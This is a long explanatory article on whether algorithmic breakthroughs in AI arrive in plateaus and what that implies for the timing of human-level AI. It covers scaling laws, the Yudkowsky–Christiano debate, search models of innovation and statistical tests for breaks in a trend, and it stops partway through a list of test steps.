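# Do algorithmic breakthroughs in AI come in plateaus, and what would that mean for when human-level AI arrives?

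## What does it mean to say that algorithms improve in plateaus?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products are the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. Each model is a neural network, a set of simple numerical units linked by connections with adjustable weights. It learns mainly by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing.

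AI systems have improved fast, but people who study this improvement disagree about its shape. Some think it comes in steps: somebody finds a much better method, researchers spend years scaling it up and refining it, the gains shrink, and then somebody finds the next one. A *breakthrough* is a single algorithmic innovation whose gain is large compared with the usual improvement in its field. An *algorithmic plateau* is the period between two breakthroughs, when developers scale up and refine the best known method and no comparably large advance replaces it. Others think progress doesn't need breakthroughs, because many small improvements add up to a steady trend.

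Both views have recent defenders. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, attributes the past decade's efficiency gains largely to "many incremental changes that stack up", and only in small part to breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained older and newer designs side by side and concluded that very few changes produced most of the progress, with the transformer contributing far more than any other. The two papers disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as an algorithm and as a gain.

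### What counts as an algorithm

In computer science, an algorithm is any step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, but researchers who measure progress in machine learning use the word for the whole recipe that turns data and computation into a working model. Gundlach and colleagues include the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of examples) and smaller parts of the training recipe, such as the schedule that sets the size of those adjustments at each stage. For example, a developer changes the architecture by replacing a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time, with a transformer, which relates all the words of a passage to one another at once.

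A better way to divide arithmetic between model size and training data is also an algorithmic innovation, even though it requires no new network design. With a fixed amount of arithmetic, developers can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any increase into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known by the name of their model, Chinchilla.

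The definition leaves room for judgment about which methods to count. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes later improvements from better fine-tuning, search over candidate answers, and chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If pre-training methods did not improve for three years while these later methods improved a great deal, a researcher who looked only at pre-training would report a plateau even though the field as a whole had kept improving.

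### Compute, data and scaling laws

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

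More parameters and more data both help, and they help in a regular way. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and data. Ho and colleagues start from the version in the Chinchilla work:

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. $E$ is the part that no model could remove, since text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error from the model's finite size, and the third is the error from finite data. Researchers estimate $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from training runs. The exponents are small, so returns diminish from the start, but they do so gradually, and the formula has no point at which they stop. Gundlach and colleagues found that in their own small transformers, the removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute, with an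 exponent of 0.093. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute eliminates about 19% of the remaining removable error.

Better algorithms are the other way to lower the loss. They may reduce the constants $a$ and $b$, or they may raise the exponents, which makes the curve fall more steeply and widens the advantage as models grow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind publication, names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key drivers of performance to date. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth rates together. Each year, hardware makers deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in *effective compute*, while warning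 that each factor is uncertain. Analysts can count chips and dollars fairly directly, but they have to infer the algorithmic factor, which is the one the argument about plateaus concerns.

### Compute-equivalent gain

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to track how much training compute a given level of capability requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that amount. As a simple illustration, it reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an average factor of roughly 2.5 a year, but the average would be the same whether the improvement came in a single leap or in seven equal yearly steps.

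To credit particular innovations, researchers use the *compute-equivalent gain*. Take an old algorithm A and a new algorithm B, and let A reach some level of performance with compute $C$. Then B reaches the same level with compute

$$C_B = \frac{C}{f(C)},$$

and $f(C)$ is the gain. If A needs $10^{18}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and B needs $5 \times 10^{17}$, the gain is 2.

The gain is a function of $C$ because it can change with scale. Some innovations save the same factor of compute at every budget, but others are *scale-dependent*. Suppose B's gain doubles whenever A's compute rises eightfold. If the gain is 2 at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it is 4 at $8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, where B needs only $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to match A. A researcher who tried B in a small experiment would see a modest gain and might well drop it.

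The measure counts only the arithmetic done in training, so it misses some valuable inventions. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some save time and energy without reducing the number of operations, while others mainly keep training stable. People who believe in hard ceilings are interested in cases where B can do something that A could not do with any amount of compute, and the measure doesn't work there because there is no $C$ at which to calculate the gain.

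### Three claims inside the plateau view

The plateau view bundles together three claims, any of which can be true or false without the others:

- (a) A few innovations supply most of the gain.
- (b) Each method approaches a ceiling, near which more compute raises performance little.
- (c) The waits between breakthroughs are long.

MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) makes a very strong version of claim (a), that just about every AI advance its readers had heard of depended on one breakthrough from the mid-1980s, a way to train networks with many layers. Scott Alexander gives a longer list of landmarks in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. It runs from neural networks in the 1950s through the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017) and chatbots shaped by human feedback (2022) to chain of thought (2024),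 but omits the mid-1980s work. There is no agreed list of breakthroughs, so how many there are and how long the gaps between them look depend a good deal on who is counting.

We can't test claim (a) by checking whether a chart of AI performance has steps, because compute keeps growing. Suppose researchers invent the imaginary algorithm B in year 0 and then invent nothing else, while developers quadruple their training compute every year, about the pace that Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs.

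| Year | Compute spent on B (FLOP) | Compute A would need (FLOP) | Gain of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 2 |
| 1 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 |
| 2 | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 16 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 32 |
| 5 | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²² | 64 |

Performance rises every year. The measured *algorithmic* gain rises too, doubling every year, although all of it comes from one idea rather than a steady stream of them. The only step is the switch in year 0, and its gain of 2 equals just six months of compute growth at this pace, so it would be easy to miss in noisy data. If the money for more compute ran out in year 3, the gain would stay at 16. Gundlach and colleagues argue that algorithmic gains in language modelling grew in a similar way, and that limits on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

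The scaling law has a floor, $E$, which is a property of the text rather than the method, and no model can get below it. People who expect a ceiling, as in claim (b), usually have other limits in mind. The loss may keep falling while the abilities that matter, such as carrying a long project through, hardly improve; developers may run out of good data; or the next improvement may cost more than anyone will pay. None of these shows up as a bend in the formula above. So a loss curve that follows the formula is decent evidence that a method still turns compute into better prediction, but weaker evidence that it still turns compute into whatever human-level work requires.

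As for claim (c), long waits don't slow progress while the existing method keeps producing gains, and a ceiling slows it only a little if the waits are short. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, accepts that there are ceilings but denies that they cause long delays. If scaling ever stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading laboratories try proposals they already have, after which scaling resumes from where it left off. Claim (b) could also be true and (a) false, in a field where every method runs out quickly but no single method contributes much.

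### What the claims imply for human-level and superhuman AI

*Human-level AI* is AI that can do the intellectual work of a competent human professional. *Superhuman AI* clearly exceeds the best humans at intellectual work in general, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Genewein and colleagues set the lower threshold at the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their upper threshold is a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Their lower threshold is lower than the one used here and their upper threshold is higher, which lengthens the interval between the two regardless of how algorithms improve.

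Claims (b) and (c) matter most for when human-level AI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI takes 100,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, human-level AI arrives in five years. If algorithmic progress stops but compute still quadruples each year, it still arrives, in a little over eight years. But if the current method has a ceiling below human level, this calculation no longer applies. The date then depends on when somebody finds the next method and how long it takes to put that method to use.

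The sources disagree on that last point. Alexander thinks a laboratory could quickly give a new method large amounts of compute, because the industry has already built the data centres. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is more cautious. It notes that engineers have to fit a new idea to existing hardware and infrastructure, that some ideas prove useful only at large scale, and that if a major conceptual breakthrough is needed, "it could take many years". Whether one is needed depends partly on what counts as a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues see a relatively broad consensus that the current approach alone will not reach human level, but they count several of the missing pieces, including the ability to keep learning after training, as evolutions of the current paradigm rather than a new one.

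Claim (a) is less directly relevant to the arrival date. It affects how much one should trust an extrapolation, because a trend that rests on two or three inventions is a weaker basis for a forecast than one that rests on several hundred.

The interval between human-level and superhuman AI depends on where the plateau's ceiling falls. If the ceiling is above both levels, the plateau need not delay the step from one to the other. If it is between them, progress pauses there until the next breakthrough. This might happen to systems that learn by imitating people and stall near the level of the people they imitate. If it is below both, the interval depends on the size of the next breakthrough, and a large enough one could take AI past the whole range of human ability at once. Plateaus can therefore delay human-level AI and also shorten the interval that follows it.

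### Plateaus and their look-alikes

The phrase "algorithmic plateau" has no agreed origin or standard definition, and writers on AI use the word "plateau" in several senses. Genewein and colleagues use it for the flat end of a scaling curve. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* applies it to slowdowns with technical or economic causes. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis expects that no known line of improvement will reach human-level generality, but he declines to say that pre-training will "plateau" because he expects it to keep progressing in some respects.

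A stalled benchmark doesn't show that algorithms have stopped improving. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so its scores stop rising once models have solved nearly all of them, however fast the models are still improving. It is just as easy to mistake rising scores for better algorithms, since compute alone can raise scores for years while the underlying method stays the same. General impressions are even weaker evidence. In November 2024, AFP's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* described a "quietly growing belief" in Silicon Valley that the breakthroughs from large models might be slowing down. Alexander's list dates chain of thought to the same year. Perhaps one method was flattening as another took over, but that belief alone can't show whether this happened. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues were citing AI systems that had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

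An S-curve shows slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off. Many processes that don't involve algorithms follow this pattern, including epidemics. A single machine-learning method may follow it too, and the flat top of its curve would be the plateau that claim (b) describes. But the record for a whole field can be a series of such curves. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander interprets the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine that each improved until they reached their limits. He also collects cases in which forecasters predicted levelling off far too early, including a 2026 forecast for AI capabilities that the next model exceeded.

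An AI winter is a collapse of funding and confidence. BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall* recalls that in 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, promised a machine with average human intelligence within a decade, and that disappointment followed. Winters and plateaus can reinforce each other, since investors leave when results stop coming. But an algorithmic plateau can also occur during a boom, while investors fund larger versions of one method, and it would then look like rapid progress from outside.

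## Why might breakthroughs come in large jumps, and why might they not?

How a plateau ends depends on how much one new idea can add at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the idea behind human-level AI could add a great deal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks large jumps are rare wherever many people are already trying hard. They debated this by text chat, on and off, from September to late November 2021. For long stretches, each complained that he couldn't tell what the other predicted, but they did identify the assumptions each view needs.

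### Small changes in design

Yudkowsky mainly disputes the inference that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights should have about 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. In his chat with Christiano, he compares AI with a nuclear pile, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, their number falls by a factor of 22,000 over 10,000 generations, and the reaction dies out. If the multiplier is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, their number grows by the same factor, and the reaction runs away.

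His favourite example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans, but nowhere near 10% of the effect humans have on the world. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added very many since the two lines split. Humans still gained many abilities, so some modest change to a chimpanzee-like design must produce a wide range of them. For example, selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could later design a nuclear plant.

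This is evidence that a new algorithm can cause a large jump only if the difference between chimpanzees and humans lies in the brain's design and not mainly in its size. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this a week later with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Christiano guesses that size, or changes that go along with size, explains most of the gap. He extrapolates from the link between brain size and intelligence among humans, and estimates that a chimpanzee would be about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky doubts the comparison, because people with such scores mostly have damaged brains, not small ones. He also asks why elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, didn't evolve human-level intelligence before we did. Cotra replies that elephants have fewer synapses.

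Cotra then made what seems the most important point in the exchange, that Yudkowsky had given reasons to believe in better brain algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but none yet for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. He answered that his model didn't require one there in the same way. This weakens the example considerably, because if most of the algorithmic improvement came earlier, human evolution looks like a long scaling-up of an old design, and the large effect at the end came from passing some threshold of scale.

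### Methods that need every part

Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't depend on chimpanzees. When he and Christiano returned to the subject in November, he said that general intelligence "starts working when you get enough pieces together and they coalesce". Even then, he argued, a system needs a lot of general intelligence to beat specialised rivals. Humans couldn't outrun cheetahs until they built vehicles, so an investor who cared about speed would have kept funding better cheetahs until very late. Likewise, the research that leads to general AI might look unprofitable until shortly before it succeeds.

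For example, suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes 11% of jobs. At 90% it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Steady improvement in the steps produces a steep rise in finished jobs, which is why Yudkowsky calls a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations almost worthless. But the rise isn't necessarily sudden. If the steps take six years to go from 80% to 99%, the rise in finished jobs also takes six years, with progress visible throughout.

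So the argument holds only if some part is missing entirely and then arrives all at once. Yudkowsky expects this. He thinks the dangerous moment is more likely to come when an innovation makes a previously impossible step possible with a lot of computing power than when it lets a step run on a tenth of the computing power. In his sketch, the innovation could look like a 20% improvement when its inventors publish it, and only later turn out to make something work in a different project.

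### Why a new idea might start small

In his November conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano rests his case on two premises. First, if many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, giant jumps are surprising and account for only a minority of the total progress. Second, if a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. He says both premises are typically true, though not laws, so he expects them to hold for the AI that transforms the economy.

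He adds that new ideas usually work badly at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew in 1903, but aircraft needed years of further work before they mattered to travellers. Christiano and colleagues described this as a difference between "innovation" and "industry". A new technology begins as a weak prototype that few people work on, and its progress becomes more predictable as more money and people go into it. In Cotra's summary, Christiano expects the major algorithmic innovations to come while AI is still weak, followed by a long period of scaling up with routine improvements. This is rather close to the plateau view, except that he doesn't expect a plateau to end in a sudden jump.

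Suppose an established method improves by a factor of 1.5 each year, and a new one starts out a tenth as good but improves by a factor of 3. The new method's performance relative to the old one doubles each year, so it catches up after about 3.3 years. The best available performance then starts improving by a factor of 3 each year instead of 1.5, but it doesn't jump. Investors who tracked both methods would have had about three years' warning, and their money would probably have helped the new one catch up sooner.

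The two men tested this on games. Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, as a clear break in the trend. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates the break, but he raised his own estimate of it while reviewing the ratings with colleagues. He first put AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, about five years ahead of schedule, and ended with a best guess of ten. He attributes the gap to how little effort had gone into Go before DeepMind, a large laboratory, overtook individual programmers. This explanation is reasonable, but he offered it after the event.

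Another test favored Christiano's view. EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, came out in late 2021, and Yudkowsky suggested that it might falsify Christiano's view outright. An outside estimate then put the improvement at roughly fourfold, which both men came to describe as ordinary for two years of software progress. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought the true figure was still uncertain, and Christiano agreed that the episode was only weak evidence.

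Christiano's view depends on the decisive line of research being crowded. When Yudkowsky asked whether it had to be in the mainstream, Christiano agreed that something like this was "a load-bearing assumption". He expects any AI that comes close to transforming the world to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. Spending has grown as he expected. But, as he and Yudkowsky had already discussed, high total spending doesn't mean that many people are working on the method that matters. All the money spent on vehicles in 1903 didn't make the Wright brothers' workshop crowded, and a trillion dollars of "AI research" could leave one promising method to a small team. Whether a field is crowded also depends on how narrowly it is defined, and nobody can define a field around an idea that nobody has had yet.

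### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts jumps for a more general reason. In 2008 he debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. There and in later writing, he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that even famous inventions need many lesser ones before they become valuable. He expected AI to follow the same pattern because he thought intelligence consists mostly of accumulated knowledge and specialised tools. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights would matter more.

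Statistics supports Hanson if his premises hold. When a year's progress is the sum of many independent improvements of similar size, good and bad luck largely cancel out. With 100 improvements a year, annual progress typically varies by about 10% from its average, compared with about 50% with only four. Progress would not be this smooth if a few improvements were far larger than the rest, or if improvements only worked in combination.

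Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, gave an updated version of the argument in a later conversation with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that the ideas found so far, including those in computer science, vary little enough in size that they average out to steady progress when thousands or millions of people contribute. He expects wild acceleration once AI helps to improve AI, but he said a huge algorithmic leap happening to come at the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle".

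Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that the history of ships and bridges has no bearing on whether a compact algorithm for scientific reasoning exists, which is a fact about computation. Cotra answered that the comparison is about how often someone finds a trick that beats the baseline by a lot when many people are trying hard to improve something. Her answer seems right, but the comparison supplies only a starting probability, which good evidence about intelligence itself could outweigh. The possibility of a compact algorithm isn't that kind of evidence without a reason to think one exists and is within reach.

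In his chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes) had refuted Hanson. GPT-3 does count against part of Hanson's view, since one general method acquired a wide range of skills without a specialist building each of them. But it is much weaker evidence on whether ideas are lumpy, because its developers had spent about 100 times as much on it as on its predecessor, as Christiano pointed out when he and colleagues compared the two.

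### Eleven arguments for a jump near human level

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the fullest list of reasons to expect a jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a concept close to human-level AI. The group measures a *discontinuity* by how many years of progress at the previous rate one advance delivers at once, and it concludes from its historical survey that discontinuities of more than about ten years are rare. It then considers eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception and finds none of them convincing, though it leaves the question open.

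Two of the arguments for a jump are based on the gap between humans and other hominids and on the large returns that extra brain size seems to bring. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for physics or engineering, so a sudden human advantage in these needn't mean a sudden improvement in whatever evolution did select for. Humans may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. And if extra hardware, the analogue of a larger brain, brought outsized gains, developers would buy it long before AGI and get those gains along the way.

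The "one algorithm" argument, which bears most directly on breakthroughs, is that intelligence might be simple enough to discover in one or a few steps. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has since made a detailed case for this possibility. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities have remained rare. It would change its mind given strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions cause discontinuities. Another argument is that AI could speed up its own improvement, causing an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but seldom come to dominate. That point concerns feedback loops in general, so measurements of a strong one in AI research would override it.

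Two more arguments for large jumps rely on how easily software can be copied. Once one AGI exists, its owners could run many copies, especially since finding and training a system takes more computing power than running it. But software makers have always been able to copy their products, and each copy normally replaces a program that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore make a jump larger, but something else has to cause it.

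According to the argument from payoff thresholds, a technology's value can jump even if the technology improves smoothly, as when slightly better boats can suddenly reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose guns fire at 100 metres per second would pay almost a hundred times as much to build the faster one, so bullet speed might leap, but value for money would hardly change. Another proposed threshold is human level, where AI overtakes its human competitors. The objection is that people differ in skill and jobs contain many tasks, so there is no single threshold.

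Uneven skills might also produce a jump. A self-driving car that is just good enough to drive everywhere may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists would become much safer as soon as such cars took over. AI Impacts replies that people usually adopt a machine's stronger skills early, as drivers did with navigation computers, although it admits that human drivers can't use a computer's reaction speed in the same way. Another argument is that a new kind of machine can start high on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and no narrower ones came before it. AI Impacts answers that if such a measure matters, it feeds into some broader, older measure, where the jump would also appear.

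The eleventh argument is that AlphaZero was a discontinuity. AI Impacts hadn't investigated this, but said that a real discontinuity, on a measure people had already worked on, would make it think one more likely for AGI. Christiano later estimated the jump in Go at ten years, which would be such a case, though few people had worked on the problem.

Most of these replies rest on the same argument, that if the mechanism caused jumps, other technologies would show them too, and they rarely do. A mistake in the historical survey would therefore weaken nearly all eleven rebuttals at once. The gun example also works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. They can bid up the cost of a 500-metre gun because they know what it would be worth, but nobody can do that for a method whose value becomes clear only after it works.

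### A search model of research

Each side's assumptions are easier to see in a simple model. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Samuel Kortum (1997) tried to explain why the number of patents had hardly grown while industry employed more and more researchers. He modeled research as a search in which each idea is a random draw and counts only if it is better than every earlier one.

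Take $n$ independent draws from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is $1/n$. Now let the total number of draws grow as $N(t) = N_0 e^{gt}$. Researchers make about $gN$ new draws a year, and each has a chance of about $1/N$ of being a record:

$$\text{records per year} \approx gN \times \frac{1}{N} = g.$$

If total draws double every two years, $g = \ln 2 / 2 \approx 0.35$, and a record comes on average every 2.9 years. The chance of going two years without a record is one half, because half of all draws are then new, and the best draw is equally likely to be in either half. The chance is one in eight for six years and one in 32 for ten, so a long wait can happen by chance alone. If researchers stop increasing their effort, records become less frequent, and after 20 years of constant effort they arrive only about once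 in 20 years.

The size of the jumps, unlike the results above, depends on how good the ideas are. Let $X$ be the logarithm of an idea's productivity, and suppose its distribution has an exponential tail, $P(X > x) = e^{-\lambda x}$. This tail has the same shape above any cutoff, so a new record beats the old one by $1/\lambda$ on average, however high the old one was. The best log productivity then grows at $g/\lambda$ a year, because the growing number of draws exactly makes up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

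Genewein and colleagues report a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. If all of it came from a single search that set one record every 2.9 years, each record would have to raise efficiency about 24-fold. Suppose instead that the training recipe has ten parts that researchers can improve separately, that each part has its own search growing at the same rate, and that the gains multiply. The same progress would then take 3.5 records a year of about 37% each. With 100 parts, it would take 35 records a year of about 3% each. Much of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky is over how many parts there are, and whether an improvement in one still works without the others.

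Progress also gets lumpier if the distribution has a fatter tail, meaning that extremely good ideas are less rare. The table compares the exponential case with one in which log productivity follows a power law, $P(X > x) = x^{-2}$. Jump sizes are relative to the average jump at the time.

| | Exponential tail | Fatter tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for any record | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Typical (median) jump | 0.69 × average | 0.41 × average |
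| Share of records that supply half the progress | 19% | 9% |
| Average wait for one of those | 15 years | 34 years |
| Their average size | 2.7 × average | 5.8 × average |

With the fatter tail, most records are smaller than with an exponential tail, and progress depends on rarer, larger ones. The average jump also grows as the best idea improves. If the tail is thinner than exponential, the average jump shrinks instead, and the field would seem to be running into a ceiling.

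The model leaves out two things. After a success, researchers mostly search among similar ideas rather than drawing at random from everything possible, so a breakthrough tends to bring a cluster of smaller improvements that gradually thins out. An idea also takes time to reach its full value. If a 24-fold improvement took five years to mature, an observer would see growth of about 1.9-fold a year. Christiano can therefore accept large records and still expect a smooth curve.

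### Smooth curves from sudden skills

A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of many discrete skills, or *quanta*, each of which it has either learned or not. Some skills are useful in far more situations than others, and training picks up the most useful ones first. If the $k$-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then a network with the first $n$ skills still has a removable error of about

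$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a power law, like the scaling laws that researchers fit to real models. Every skill still arrives in a single step, but the steps become too small to see. If $\alpha = 1$, for example, the eleventh skill removes about 9% of the remaining error, and the 1,001st about 0.1%.

Michaud and colleagues first checked this on an artificial problem made of many small logic tasks, some much more common than others. Networks went abruptly from guessing to near-perfect answers on each task, while their average error fell smoothly. In real language models, the error on some individual words dropped sharply at a certain model size, but on others it declined gradually, perhaps because several skills contribute to the same prediction.

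The model describes what happens as developers scale up one method, so it doesn't directly predict how much a new algorithm would add. It does imply that a particular ability could improve suddenly while the loss falls steadily, especially if the ability is rarely used and hardly affects the average. To bend the whole curve, a new algorithm would have to make many skills learnable at about the same time. Yudkowsky thinks some change in brain design did this for our ancestors.

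## How would one test for plateaus?

A study has to test the plateau view's three claims, about concentrated gains, ceilings and long waits, one at a time, because a chart of AI progress alone can't settle the question. It also needs a null hypothesis, which describes what the data would look like if nothing unusual were happening. The search model can serve as one, since it predicts random waits and a known mix of large and small jumps.

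### Do a few innovations supply most of the gain?

Algorithmic gains multiply, so it makes sense to add up their logarithms. Suppose a study lists $n$ innovations with compute-equivalent gains $g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n$, starting with the largest. The largest $k$ of them supply the share

$$S_k = \frac{\ln g_1 + \cdots + \ln g_k}{\ln g_1 + \cdots + \ln g_n}.$$

If one innovation cuts the necessary compute eightfold and three others each halve it, the four together cut it 64-fold, and the largest accounts for $\ln 8 / \ln 64$, or half, of the logarithmic reduction. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a similar measure for 38 trends in technology. On average, 16% of the logarithmic progress came from jumps that clearly broke with the past trend and delivered at least a century's worth of progress at once.

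Studies can easily overstate the share of progress that comes from large improvements, because small ones often go unrecorded. The measured gain from each innovation can also depend on which older algorithm researchers compare it with.

A second test uses the size distribution. One would calculate the average amount by which innovations with log gains above some cutoff exceed it, then repeat the calculation with higher cutoffs. The average excess stays the same if the tail is exponential, but doubles when the cutoff doubles if the tail follows the power law described earlier. In the power-law case, a few enormous innovations matter more than all the ordinary ones. The test needs a long list of innovations because only a handful lie above a high cutoff.

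### Are the waits random?

One can test the timing of breakthroughs by counting them in equal periods, such as decades, and comparing the variance of the counts with their mean. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate, the two are about equal. Clusters make the variance larger, which statisticians call *overdispersion*, and regular spacing makes it smaller. The pattern affects forecasts because, after 15 years without a breakthrough, regular spacing would suggest that one is due, while random arrivals would leave the expected wait unchanged.

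Economists have long argued about Joseph Schumpeter's proposal that basic innovations come in clusters and drive long waves of growth. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, tested several precise definitions of clustering and found support only for the weakest, overdispersion. Overdispersion needn't mean that one breakthrough sets off others, since it would also appear if the rate of innovation drifted with research spending. By contrast, de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted yearly counts for 1764–1976 and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The evidence for the 61-year cycle is thin, because the data cover only three and a half repetitions of it.

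Lists of AI breakthroughs are much shorter. Suppose a historian names six in 60 years, the record ends at the sixth, and breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate. The average wait is 10 years, but the true mean wait $\theta$ could be quite different. With $n$ breakthroughs in $T$ years,

$$\frac{2T}{\theta} \sim \chi^2_{2n}.$$

Here $2T = 120$, and the chi-square distribution has 12 degrees of freedom. Its middle 95% runs from 4.40 to 23.34, so the 95% interval for the mean wait is

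$$\frac{120}{23.34} \le \theta \le \frac{120}{4.40},$$

or about 5 to 27 years. The list can't distinguish a field that has a breakthrough every five years from one that has a breakthrough once in a generation. With 25 breakthroughs and the same average, the interval would still run from 7 to about 15 years, and with 100 it would run from about 8 to 12.

Six waits provide even less evidence about the pattern. If arrivals are random and the waits average 10 years, the longest of the six is typically about 24 years and the shortest less than two. Many people would call the long wait a plateau and the short one a cluster.

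### Does the old method level off?

The best test for a ceiling is to train an old and a new method on the same data at many compute budgets and compare their scaling curves. If the plateau view is right, the old method's error will level off while the new method's error keeps falling. If the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, or if its advantage grows while the old method's error keeps falling along its own power law, there is no ceiling.

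Researchers need a wide range of budgets to detect a plateau. The table shows two hypothetical error curves, one with no limit and one that can't fall below 0.40, which agree at the two smallest budgets.

| Compute | Removable error, no limit | Removable error, limit at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

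At 100 times the starting compute, the curves differ by only 4%, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. At 10,000 times, they differ by 27%. Fitting a curve to the smaller runs and predicting the largest ones in advance is a better test than fitting a curve to all of them afterwards. The old method also needs proper tuning at each size, or it may level off only because of poor settings. Loss is an imperfect measure of useful ability, so careful researchers also repeat the comparison on the tasks that matter.

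### Looking for breaks in a trend

Often researchers have only a time series, such as the best score at each date, and want to know whether its growth rate changed. Economists commonly use a procedure that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, explain how to apply it. For a measure that grows exponentially, the steps are:

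1. Fit one straight line to the logarithm of the measure and add up the squared errors.
2. Pick a possible break date, fit separate lines before and after it, and add up the squared errors again. Try every date that leaves at least 15% of the data on each side, and keep the best.
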